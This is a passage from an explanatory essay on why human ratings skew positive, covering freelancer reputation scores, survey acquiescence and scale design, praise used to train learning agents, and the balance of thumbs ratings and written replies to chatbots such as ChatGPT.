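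With only two possible ratings, lying partly limits itself. When many good ratings are undeserved, a good rating is worth less, so a bad one does the freelancer less harm by comparison and raters find it easier to be honest. The ratchet needs intermediate scores, whose meaning can get worse as the average rises. The two-rating model therefore explains why ratings settle at an inflated level better than it explains why people came to see four stars as a bad rating.

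### Guilt or fear

A later change at the freelancing site helps to distinguish guilt from fear of retaliation. In March 2015 the site announced that it would publish each freelancer's average private score. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which. Because private scores now affected other employers' decisions, employers who didn't want to hurt a freelancer's prospects had a new reason to be generous, while those who feared only an angry reply did not.

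Private scores began to rise as soon as they were published, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. The scores rose by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale relative to what the review text predicted, and the gap kept growing in the following months. This supports guilt as a motive, though the increase is small. Filippas and colleagues also suggest that freelancers may have pressured employers by telling them how much the private scores now mattered. The private scores already averaged more than 9 out of 10 before they were published, so they were strongly skewed even when confidential.

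### When the thing rated is a machine

Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation in product ratings, because a low score for a film doesn't harm anyone the rater has dealt with. Product ratings tend to have lower averages and a wider spread than ratings of people, and they sometimes fall over time. They can still skew positive, as Amazon's did in 2005, but guilt and fear of revenge are unlikely to be the main reasons.

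The same reasoning applies to a chatbot, which has no wages to lose and can't give its user a bad review. Some of the appraisal experiments offer a rough parallel because they asked people to rate employees who existed only on paper or on video. Jawahar and Williams found that the purpose of the rating made a difference of 0.41 standard deviations when raters had observed people directly, 0.15 for written descriptions and −0.04 for videos. These figures are uncertain, with only four studies of written descriptions and two of videos, but they fit the idea that raters soften their verdicts mainly for people they could affect.

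Raters could soften bad verdicts on a program even if they don't believe it has feelings. Someone used to being polite in conversation may stay polite when talking to a program, and a rater may want to spare the feelings of the people who built it. Praise meant to encourage a learner is different, because the rater is trying to change what the machine does next.

Anonymity protects the rater but not the person rated. It should therefore remove most of the fear of revenge or blame and leave the guilt, which would explain why private scores rose even though freelancers couldn't trace them. If a company asks its staff to test a chatbot that their colleagues built, anonymous forms will help much more if the staff are afraid of annoying those colleagues than if they don't want a colleague's project to fail.

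## The form of the question produces the skew

The way a questionnaire is written may also lead people to rate something favourably, even if a low rating would hurt nobody's feelings. Survey researchers have studied this since the 1940s. In the rating model above, the wording of a question can shift the inner score, and the answer options set the cut-points.

Choi and Pak sort their 48 biases by whether they come from a single question, from the questionnaire as a whole or from the way researchers administer it. Most have no particular direction. If a form offers "5 or less" and "5-25" cigarettes a day, for example, someone who smokes exactly five doesn't know which box to tick. These are the main ones that could raise or lower a rating:

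| Bias | What people do | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-saying | Answer yes to every question | Up if "yes" is praise, down if it is a complaint |
| Positive satisfaction | Say they are satisfied when asked about satisfaction | Up |
| Leading question | Follow a hint in the wording | Towards the answer hinted at |
| Faking good | Give the answer they think the researcher wants | Usually up |
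| End aversion | Avoid the strongest options | Towards the middle |
| Faking bad | Report extra symptoms to qualify for support | Down |
| Primacy and recency | Favour the first options on paper, or the last ones in an interview | Depends on the order |

Choi and Pak's catalogue is more useful as a checklist than as evidence, because it rarely gives the size of an effect. Its term "positive satisfaction", also called "positive skew", describes the skew without explaining it. The example given asks people whether they are satisfied with their family, career and marriage, and "yes" is the favourable answer each time. Someone who ticks "yes" three times may be satisfied, may say yes to everything, or may not want to admit to an unhappy marriage.

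### Saying yes when in doubt

In 1942 the psychologist Lee Cronbach described a tendency among students to answer "true" on true-false exams. He later called such habits "response sets". Samuel Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* applies the term to any habit or temporary disposition that makes people answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. The tendency to answer "true", known as acquiescence, operates mainly when people are unsure.

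Acquiescence makes some questions less informative than others. Suppose a strong student knows 80% of the answers on a true-false exam and a weak one knows 40%, and both put "true" for three-quarters of the statements they are unsure about. On true statements, the strong student gets 95% right and the weak one 85%, a gap of 10 points. On false statements, they get 85% and 55%, a gap of 30 points.

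Something similar happens outside exams. *True or False Keying Direction and Acquiescence* (2024) used a questionnaire of 162 items about social and emotional skills, such as managing oneself and getting on with others. Agreeing counted as having the skill on half of the items, and disagreeing counted as having it on the other half. Scores from the second half were almost twice as strongly related to results on a language and maths test. Correcting for acquiescence narrowed this gap. People with weaker test results probably agreed more often, which raised their scores on the first half and lowered them on the second.

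In 1960 Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston argued that some people acquiesce by temperament, and found these "yeasayers" to be more extroverted, expressive and impulsive than others. People may also agree with a statement out of deference to the researcher, who they assume believes it.

The political psychologist Jon Krosnick put more weight on the effort that answering takes. To answer a question carefully, people have to understand it, search their memory, form a judgement and match it to one of the options. Those who are tired or unmotivated may settle for the first answer they can defend, which Krosnick called satisficing. People tend to look first for reasons a statement might be true, so that answer is often "agree". Someone who is asked whether a chatbot's explanation was clear might remember one clear sentence and agree, without trying to recall a muddled one.

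### How much acquiescence changes the answers

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly give half the respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. If nobody acquiesces and both groups understand the wording, the share who agree with the statement should match the share who disagree with its opposite.

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed one such experiment and repeated it on two online survey panels. The statements were about real and invented events from American election campaigns, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump". In the table, "not sure" counts as half an acceptance.

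| Survey | Accepted the statement | Rejected its opposite | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid panel, 2020 | 59% | 45% | 15 |
| Lucid panel, 2025 | 56% | 44% | 12 |
| Bovitz panel, 2025 | 52% | 47% | 5 |

Bovitz is the higher-quality panel, and Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents distorted the Lucid results. On Lucid, people who said they had a postgraduate degree acquiesced the most, which contradicts decades of research. This pattern was weaker but still present among people who passed every attention check. On Bovitz, where the researchers could check people's education against the company's records, education made no difference to acquiescence.

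The difference between the panels fits Krosnick's account. Random clicking wouldn't produce a gap, because someone who clicks at random accepts a statement as often as they reject its opposite, so the careless respondents must have leaned towards "true". Companies that pay people to rate AI outputs should therefore expect more acquiescence from raters who don't care about the task, at least if the task is to agree or disagree with statements.

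Acquiescence of this size can't produce a strong positive skew by itself. If it affects both wordings equally, each result is off by half the gap, or about 2.5 points on Bovitz and 6 or 7 on Lucid. An evenly divided population would then appear to be 52% to 57% in favour, well below the 80% thumbs-up that the company in the earlier example collected.

The experiment may overstate the effect on ratings, because people who have just read an answer usually know more about it than they remember about an old election. But a rater who can't follow the answer may be as unsure as the survey respondents were.

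Some wording effects work against acquiescence. People are more willing to reject "This policy is bad" than to accept "This policy is good", perhaps because someone with a lukewarm opinion finds both words too strong. This narrows the gap between opposite wordings, so acquiescence may be large even when the gap is small.

### Asking the same person both ways

A split ballot measures acquiescence across a group. To estimate it for one person, researchers can ask that person both questions. Suppose raters say how far they agree with two statements about a chatbot's answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Let $o$ be how far the rater's opinion is above neutral and $a$ the rater's acquiescence. Then

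$$\text{"The answer was clear"} = 3 + o + a$$
$$\text{"The answer was confusing"} = 3 - o + a$$

Half the difference between the two responses gives the opinion. Their average minus 3 gives the acquiescence.

| Rater | "Clear" | "Confusing" | Opinion, $o$ | Acquiescence, $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the form had asked only whether the answer was clear, Anna and Ben would have seemed equally pleased, and Carla more pleased than either. But Ben and Carla actually have the same opinion, and Anna has no opinion either way.

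The method assumes that the statements are exact opposites, but Anna may have found the beginning clear and the end confusing. Researchers therefore need several pairs of statements before they can call someone a yeasayer. The method can also underestimate an opinion when a rating reaches the top of the scale. A rater with an opinion of 2 and an acquiescence of 1 should give a 6 for clarity but can only give a 5, so the calculation puts the opinion at 1.5.

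Even so, allowing for acquiescence can help explain puzzling results. A German questionnaire measures how much people feel in control of their own lives, with some items worded in the opposite direction. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* (2026) found that the questionnaire's items fitted a single underlying trait once the analysis accounted for acquiescence.

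Reversed items also have a drawback, because people misread them. Suppose 80% of raters find an answer clear, nobody acquiesces and 10% of people overlook the "not" in "The answer was not clear". Then 74% will reject that statement, and the 6-point gap will look like acquiescence. If only 20% find the answer clear, the same mistake produces a 6-point gap in the other direction. A word like "confusing" avoids the "not", but may not mean exactly the opposite of "clear".

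*Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* (2013) goes further, arguing that reversing items is almost never a good way to prevent or deal with biased answers. That seems too strong for acquiescence, given the results above. But reversed items don't make careless people read more carefully, and including them in the total score only helps if people understood them.

A form can also avoid asking people whether they agree. Instead of presenting the statement "Nurses were rude", it can ask how the nurses treated the patient, with options from "very polite" to "very rude". Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, had adopted this kind of question.

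Aletras, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Satisfaction Measurement*, tested whether the form of a question affects ratings, with 400 patients in a Greek hospital. They gave a randomly chosen half of the patients statements to agree or disagree with, and gave the rest direct questions on the same subjects. Ratings for nursing were slightly higher with direct questions, while ratings for the organisation of care were slightly higher with statements. Neither form was better at avoiding a ceiling effect, and the researchers found no consistent sign of acquiescence.

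They suggest that concerns about acquiescence in health care may be overstated. The patients had first-hand experience of the nurses, so they probably needed to guess less than people answering questions about old elections. But with 200 patients in each group, the margin of error for a difference on a single question is about 8 to 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on the Bovitz panel.

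### The dispute over response styles

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether acquiescence matters. An early dispute was over the F scale, a 1950 questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes. Agreeing with any item counted as authoritarian, so people who agreed with everything scored as authoritarian. By 1960, some researchers thought that such habits, which they called response styles, explained much of what personality tests measured.

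In 1965 Leonard Rorer called the idea that some people are yeasayers in general a myth, because different measures of acquiescence hardly correlated with one another. Jack Block argued in the same year that the main dimensions of a widely used personality test remained when he balanced the "true" and "false" items. Rorer's critics replied that the measures were at fault. They found that on questionnaires with equal numbers of opposite items, people who agreed more with some items also agreed more with the rest.

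Messick reviewed the evidence that acquiescence is a personality trait in *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (1966), and wrote about acquiescence again in *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles* (1987). *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* (2024) cites estimates from 11% to 60% for the prevalence of response styles, and up to 43% for the share of the variation in answers that they explain. These estimates vary widely and also cover other habits, such as choosing extreme options, so they can't show how much acquiescence adds to a positive skew.

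Much of this dispute is about whether some people agree more readily than others, while the positive skew is in the average rating. If everyone had the same slight tendency to agree, no one would stand out as a yeasayer, but agreement would still be too high. Rorer could therefore have been right about the trait without ruling out acquiescence as a cause of the skew. The split-ballot experiments are better evidence on that question, and they suggest that acquiescence has a real but usually modest effect.

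### Hints and respectable answers

A question's wording can also favour one side when respondents aren't asked to agree with a statement. Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues describe an experiment in which one version of a question mentioned only support for a proposed law, while another added "or do you oppose such a law". Adding those words cut support from 38.3% to 29.4%.

Satisfaction surveys can give the same hint by asking "How satisfied were you?" instead of "How satisfied or dissatisfied were you?" *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* explains that naming only the positive option implies it is the correct answer, while naming both lets people know they may complain. But leading questions don't always raise ratings. Choi and Pak warn that a question beginning "Don't you agree that" leads people to answer no.

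People also prefer answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability. Unlike the employers in the last section, who were kind to protect the freelancer's prospects, these raters are protecting their own image. In early tests, this was hard to distinguish from honesty. Someone who denies having disturbing thoughts may be hiding them, but most healthy people can honestly deny them. In 1960 Crowne and Marlowe, in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, tried to solve this by asking about widely admired virtues that few people can honestly claim many of, such as never being irritated by a request for a favour.

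In interviews for *Organizational readiness for implementation* (2025), clinic staff explained why a survey about their workplaces had produced such high scores. Some said that people try to give the answer a survey is looking for, and one said they would have scored the clinic highly to avoid making it look bad. Others blamed the survey's length, saying that tired people click through to the end. Some of these explanations are guesses about other people's motives, but they show how several causes can operate in one survey.

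### Labels, middles and ceilings

The options on a scale affect how many ratings count as positive. A common set for patient surveys is "excellent", "very good", "good", "fair" and "poor", which has three favourable labels and at most two unfavourable ones. If people chose each option equally often, 60% of their answers would be favourable. On a five-point scale from "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied" with a neutral middle, the figure would be 40%.

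However, extra favourable labels also let pleased people make finer distinctions. Someone who would tick "satisfied" on the balanced scale must choose between "good" and "very good" on the unbalanced one. Unbalanced labels can therefore increase the share of favourable answers even though fewer people choose the top rating.

Ratings can skew strongly even when the labels are balanced. *Patient satisfaction with the implementation of the family medicine model* (2026) used a balanced scale at a Kuwaiti clinic. On each question, 74% to 81% of patients were "very satisfied" and at most 2% were dissatisfied. *The EUROPEP questionnaire for patient's evaluation of general practice care* used the unbalanced set in Bulgaria, and on every question but one, more than half of the patients chose "excellent". The clinics and patients differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

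Adding up the answers to many questions may not remove a ceiling effect. *Psychometric properties of the Press Ganey® Outpatient Medical Practice Survey* found that 29% of outpatients in one American survey had the highest possible total score across 24 questions.

A longer scale may reduce the skew a little. The Swiss patient survey in *Designing questionnaires* compared a short scale with a label for every option to a longer numerical scale with labels only at the ends. Fewer patients chose the top of the longer scale, but the answers on it were almost as skewed. Some of the difference may come from the order of the options, because people tend to take the first satisfactory one they see. The best option was on the left of the short scale and on the right of the longer one.

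The scope of a question can also affect the ratings people give. *Regional variations in inpatient satisfaction* (2026) reports that 62% to 75% of patients in Saudi hospitals rated individual services "very good", but only 48% gave that rating to their care overall. Perhaps patients answering the overall question also considered problems that no other question asked about. Few patients seem to have avoided the ends of the scale, since "very bad" was at least as common as "bad" on every question except the overall one.

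Removing the middle option forces undecided people to take a side. Suppose 30% of users like an answer, 20% dislike it and 50% have no strong view. With a neutral option, positive ratings outnumber negative ones by 3 to 2. If users can only choose thumbs up or thumbs down, and four-fifths of the undecided users press up, the ratio becomes 7 to 3. One reason to expect undecided users to press up is the positivity offset described earlier, a slight lean towards approval when people know little. Choi and Pak report no consensus on whether an odd or even number of options is better.

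### Thumbs and quality scores

Acquiescence in the strict sense requires a statement or a yes-or-no question. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with no accompanying text have neither, and the same is true of a quality scale from 1 to 5. But if a developer writes "Was this answer helpful?" above the buttons, pressing thumbs up means saying yes, so users can acquiesce. The question also mentions only the favourable possibility.

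Satisficing can affect every format. A rater may need to check a calculation or look up a fact before marking an answer down, but can give a thumbs-up or a 4 without checking if the answer looks fine. This would raise the ratings of answers with hidden errors most, so subtracting a constant from every rating would not correct it. Social desirability can also affect every format if raters think someone will judge them by their ratings.

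The other effects depend on the options. Thumbs ratings have no middle option, so undecided users have to pick a side or not rate at all. They also can't separate a good answer from an excellent one. A five-point scale can, but only if raters keep the top score for excellent answers. Otherwise the ratings give a reward model little information about the differences between good answers. End aversion, the reluctance to choose the most extreme options, can't affect thumbs ratings because they have no milder options. On a five-point scale, it would reduce the ceiling effect by moving some ratings from 5 to 4.

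A company could measure acquiescence in its feedback with a split ballot, asking half of its users "Was this answer helpful?" and the other half "Was this answer unhelpful?" Suppose 80% say yes to the first question and 30% say yes to the second. If acquiescence affects both equally and the same kinds of users respond, the true share of users who found the answers helpful is 75%, halfway between the 80% who said yes to the first question and the 70% who said no to the second. Most of the skew would therefore have another cause.

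## Praise as a way of teaching

The explanations so far assume that a rating reports the rater's opinion, perhaps a softened or distorted one. But people who train an agent also want to change what it does next. A parent claps at a baby's wobbly step to encourage another, not to judge how well the baby walks. If trainers use rewards the same way, a high share of positive rewards may be weak evidence that the agent performs well.

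### Teaching a robot to bake

In Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game described earlier, a simulated robot moves between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can pick up, put down or use flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. One correct way of baking the cake takes 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt and send the robot back to the start.

Thomaz had 18 people train the robot. They couldn't control it or give it instructions, but at any moment they could send it a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down. They gave about three rewards for every four actions. According to the MIT Media Lab paper *Sophie's Kitchen*, all but one taught it the task.

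On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive, or about 2.3 for every negative one. According to Knox and Stone, Thomaz and Breazeal found that 16 of the 18 players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training. This counts against Thomaz's first explanation, that players gave more praise because the robot was improving. Some of the early praise may still have been sincere, because a robot that acts almost at random will sometimes pick up the flour when the recipe calls for it. Players may also have seen little need to punish the worst mistakes, which ended the attempt anyway.

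Some players also seem to have used rewards to guide the robot's next action. They could attach a reward to an object, which the instructions described as feedback on what the robot had done. But 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, which Thomaz takes to mean "pick this up next". When one of five objects is the right one, a positive reward can identify it, while a negative reward only rules out one of the others. Players who want to guide the robot therefore have a reason to give positive rewards before it has done anything right.

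### Encouragement or a lack of response

Thomaz suggests that players treated the robot as a social partner that needed encouragement. Some players said in interviews that they thought positive feedback would be better for learning. Thomaz and Breazeal also proposed that players stopped punishing the robot because it seemed to ignore them.

The robot's learning rule shows how players could get that impression. After each action, the robot updated an estimate:

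$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + 0.3\,\big[\,r + 0.75 \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The reward it has just received is $r$, and its current situation is $s'$. The discount factor, 0.75, sets how much later reward counts. If all the estimates are zero, a reward of −1 lowers $Q(s,a)$ to −0.3. The robot is then less likely to choose that action the next time it is in the same situation, but that may be many actions later. Until then it behaves much as before, which looks fine after praise but looks like disobedience after punishment.

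Players did give up on signals that seemed to have no effect. Many tried attaching rewards to objects and later stopped, and they said in interviews that these rewards didn't seem to work. They were right, because the program treated object rewards like any other reward. But giving up on ineffective signals can't easily explain why players gave mostly praise from the start, unless they gave up on punishment very quickly.

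Encouragement fits the early praise better as an explanation, and another experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal supports it more directly. They gave trainers a separate button for motivating the agent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues report in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that trainers with this button used the ordinary rewards less to encourage the agent, and that the agent learned better as a result.

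Thomaz also built a version of the robot that reacted to punishment at once. If the last reward was below −0.25, the robot reversed its last action where it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. It couldn't reverse some actions, such as adding eggs to the bowl. Ninety-seven people trained either the original robot or the new one online.

| Average per player | Original robot | Robot that undid actions | Change |
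|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 | −37% |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.4 | 3.9 | −40% |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | −21% |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 | −12% |
| Different situations visited | 48 | 42 | −13% |

All the differences except the one in total actions were statistically significant. The robot learned faster when it treated a punishment as a request to go back. But the evaluation didn't measure the balance of rewards, so it can't show whether people punish more when punishment has a visible effect. Backing away from trouble might also have reduced failures, whatever players meant by a negative reward.

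### Praise for poor play

In Knox and Stone's own count, which covers two other tasks, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment. Of these 46 people, 27 taught an agent to play Tetris, and 19 taught a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it could reach the top of one. The one exception, a trainer of the car, gave equal amounts of reward and punishment.

Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that cleared fewer than ten lines a game, and many of these agents averaged less than one. All eight trainers still gave more reward than punishment. Even a bad game contains some well-placed pieces, so each reward could have been sincere. But a developer who judged these agents by the balance of reward and punishment would have greatly overestimated how well they played.

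The skew was weaker in a later experiment, in which 42 people recruited online taught a robot to navigate a small maze. Only two-thirds of them gave more positive than negative reward. Knox and Stone randomly assigned the trainers to robots that gave different weight to future rewards. The more weight a robot gave to future rewards, the less positive its trainer's rewards tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.54). One trainer said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. So trainers may adjust their balance of praise and punishment to what seems to work, as the second explanation for Sophie's Kitchen assumes.

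People can also be quite harsh about an agent's performance. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, recruited 900 people to watch recordings of agents playing Atari games and rate each performance from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). These were the average ratings for the first recording that people saw:

| Agent's skill | Pong | Beam Rider | Breakout |
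|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Moderate | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| High | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

This fits the idea that people praise poor play because they are trying to teach, but the difference from Tetris could also come from the rating method. The Atari viewers rated a whole game on a labelled scale, while the Tetris trainers could respond to single moves. A better test would show everyone the same recordings and tell only half of them that the agent was learning from their ratings.

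Ramesh and colleagues also found that people rated a moderately good agent higher after watching a weak one, and lower after watching a strong one. This contrast effect could raise ratings during training, because a trainer who remembers a learner's worst attempts may be impressed by a mediocre one. It could also lower ratings later, once the trainer expects good performances.

### When the praise stops

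Trainers may stop praising an agent because they are satisfied with it. In 2006, Charles Isbell and colleagues described Cobot, a software agent in the online community LambdaMOO. Cederborg and colleagues report that people gave Cobot more positive than negative reward, but stopped giving positive rewards once Cobot appeared to have learned what they wanted.

In Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, players gave more rewards per action as training went on, at least through the first three quarters. Many said they did so after realising their rewards were helping. The two findings are compatible if people reward a learner more while they can see it improving and less once it no longer needs their help.

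An agent that counts silence as a reward of zero gradually unlearns a correct action if its trainer is satisfied and stops praising it. Suppose the agent's estimate for the action is 1, and it considers only immediate reward and moves its estimate 30% of the way towards each new reward, as the baking robot did. Once the praise stops, the estimate falls to 0.7 after one repetition, 0.34 after three and 0.17 after five.

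### Rewards as messages

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that rewards from a teacher work best when the learner treats them as information about an action's value rather than as something to collect. They describe a toddler who struggles to open a box. Her mother smiles and then has to leave, but the toddler keeps trying until she succeeds. If she had been trying only to earn smiles, she should have given up once there were none to earn, just as a forager abandons a path that no longer leads to honey. Instead, she took the smile to mean that she was on the right track.

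Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used rewards and punishments to train a virtual dog to follow a path to a goal. Nearly everyone rewarded the dog for walking along the path as well as for reaching the end. Some of the dogs ran on a standard program that maximised reward, so they went back to an earlier part of the path and walked it again, and people kept rewarding them for it. This makes little sense if the rewards were meant as incentives, because they gave the dogs a reason not to finish. It makes sense if people used rewards to tell the dogs they were going the right way, since that was still true when the dogs repeated part of the path.

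If people use praise to teach, their ratings can skew positive without any false praise. Suppose the baking robot takes six correct steps, earns a positive reward for each, then puts the eggs in the oven and earns a negative one. About 86% of its rewards are positive, and all seven are accurate, but the robot has not made a cake. The share of positive rewards therefore does not measure how well the robot bakes.

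Cederborg and colleagues tested a related approach, in which the agent treats each reward as a verdict on its choice of action. They asked 26 people to watch videos of Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects food in a maze while avoiding a ghost, and to press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The program assumed that people were right 70% of the time. If an action received $\delta$ more positive than negative verdicts, the program put the probability that it was good at

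$$\frac{0.7^{\delta}}{0.7^{\delta} + 0.3^{\delta}}$$

One positive verdict gives a probability of 70%, two give 84%, and one positive and one negative give 50%. The program used these probabilities to guide its actions while it learned from the game's points. The verdicts earned it no points, so repeating an action to collect more praise did not add to its score.

Over 1,000 games on one board, the agent scored an average of 462 with people's verdicts and 426 without them. On the other board, it averaged 413 with them and 354 without. It also scored higher with people's verdicts than with those of a simulated teacher (444 and 372), which knew only one winning strategy and rejected other good moves. So the approach works in a simple game, but the experiment doesn't show that it works better than treating the same verdicts as rewards to maximise, because no agent was trained that way.

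### What silence means

The volunteers who judged Pac-Man's moves gave no verdict on about 30% of them, even though the game paused after each move. Robert Loftin and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that trainers differ in what they mean by silence. Some praise correct actions and say nothing about wrong ones, while others punish wrong actions and say nothing about correct ones.

To see how much this matters, suppose an agent gets half of its actions right, and two trainers never give a false verdict:

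| | Mostly praises | Mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of praising a correct action | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of punishing a wrong action | 10% | 80% |
| Positive share of all verdicts | 89% | 11% |
| Chance that an action was correct if the trainer said nothing | 18% | 82% |

The agent performs equally well with both trainers, but one gives overwhelmingly positive verdicts and the other overwhelmingly negative ones. The missing verdicts skew the record, just as missing reviews do when dissatisfied customers don't leave them. But these trainers use silence to communicate, so an agent that knows a trainer's habit can also learn from the silence.

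Cederborg and colleagues tried different ways of interpreting silence in the Pac-Man verdicts. The agent learned better when they counted silence as a sign that the action was good, even when they had told people that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better. On eBay, by contrast, buyers who stayed silent often seem to have been mildly disappointed. The difference may arise because a trainer speaks up when the learner needs correcting, while a disappointed buyer may see little point in complaining about a finished sale.

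However, the Pac-Man result may depend on the videos, which showed better-than-random play. The agent learned better from data that labelled every move good than from data that labelled every move bad. Treating silence as approval might therefore have helped regardless of what people meant by their silence, but it could do harm when an agent plays badly.

### More recent studies of robots

Researchers still build robots that learn from simple praise and criticism. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a small humanoid robot that plays a Space Invaders game beside a person, who can give it positive or negative feedback as it plays. She wants to combine this with implicit feedback, which people give without deliberately rating the robot. Such feedback might help separate encouragement from approval, because someone can press "good job" while looking disappointed.

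In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) directly measured how far feedback skews positive, but with only 14 people. Participants watched recordings of a robot arm trying to move a soft toy, and pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative. Half of the recordings showed clear failures. The robot's head was a tablet that displayed either a plain face or a cuter one with larger eyes. The ratio of positive to negative feedback averaged 1.7 for the plain face and 2.7 for the cute one.

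If the effect of the face is real, it supports the idea that people praise to encourage the robot over the idea that they give up on punishment. The robots were shown in recordings, which can't respond to feedback, so punishment was equally useless with both faces and giving up on it wouldn't explain a difference between them. Many participants also encouraged both robots or said things like "is trying his best". But the difference between the faces fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061), and the ratios varied widely between people.

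Most of these experiments used a few dozen people and agents with simple tasks, so they are weak evidence about how people rate a chatbot. Trainers in Sophie's Kitchen watched one robot improve and could believe that their praise was helping. A chatbot user who presses thumbs-up usually sees no change in the next answer, so they have less reason to use the button to teach.

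## Ratings of AI systems: how positive they are and what training on them has done

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that 86% of the thumbs ratings users gave ChatGPT's answers were thumbs up. Metz and colleagues predicted a positive skew in ratings of AI systems without this kind of data. But two research teams that looked for praise and complaints in users' messages to chatbots found far more complaints than praise.

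### Thumbs under ChatGPT's answers

The 86% comes from a sample of one in every 10,000 ChatGPT conversations between June 2024 and June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues kept only the answers that a user had rated and then followed with another message, about 60,000 answers in all. This excludes people who rated an answer and then stopped. Some of them had probably got what they needed and others had given up, so it's unclear whether excluding them raises or lowers the figure.

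The share of thumbs-up alone can't show whether the skew is bias. Chatterji and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify whether users seemed satisfied, based on their next messages, in a much larger sample. Good reactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025. If those ratios reflect how many answers were good, most of the skew in the thumbs is deserved. The six-to-one ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down could then arise if satisfied users rated only 1.5 to 2 times as often as dissatisfied ones, or if some dissatisfied users pressed thumbs-up.

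GPT-5's judgements are poor evidence. On 149 test messages, its agreement with human annotators was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.20), which suggests that a user's next message often doesn't show whether they were satisfied. After a thumbs-up, GPT-5 was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message good as bad, but after a thumbs-down it was equally likely to use either label. Thumbs-up are so common that, at these rates, roughly half of the messages it labelled bad would have come from people who had just pressed thumbs-up.

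The ratio of good to bad reactions also varied by topic. It was above 7 for self-expression, which includes chitchat and talk about feelings, but 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. ChatGPT may have been worse at the last two, or its failures there may have been easier to see. Users can tell when code doesn't run, for example, but someone chatting about their day has little to mark as wrong.

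### What people write in reply

For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), one of the researchers read conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. After setting aside chats that were offensive or not in English, 223 remained, and 77 of them contained feedback. These were the 101 cases:

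| What the user did | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 |
| Asked for something the answer lacked | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted…" | 18 |
| Pointed out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Counting the first four rows as negative gives ten negative cases for every positive one. That is a broad definition of a complaint, because it includes requests for clarification. Don-Yehiya and colleagues place these somewhere between praise and criticism, since such a request implies that the answer was on the right track. Only 31 users said outright that the model was wrong, about 3.4 for every user who praised it.

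A program then searched the whole collection and extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 negative ones for each positive one. This larger count is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 43% of what the program flagged in the test conversations matched feedback the human reader had marked.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled users' messages in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS and from WildChat, which gave users free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. Here too, negative feedback was frequent in later messages and praise was rare.

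Some of this negative feedback reflects a change in the request rather than a fault in the response, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a language model classified only 48% of negative feedback as something that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Halving the 92 negative cases in the table would still leave about five for each positive one.

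Side by side, the figures are as follows. Nobody in the table worked as a paid rater.

| Feedback | Who gave it | Positive share |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs on ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Users who then wrote another message | 86% |
| Replies to ChatGPT in July 2025, judged by GPT-5 | Users in general | Over 80% of those it called good or bad |
| Replies in LMSYS, judged by a person | People trying out language models | 9% |
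| The same, counting only outright complaints as negative | The same | 23% |
| Replies in LMSYS, judged by a program | The same | About 6% |

### Why a button and a reply can disagree

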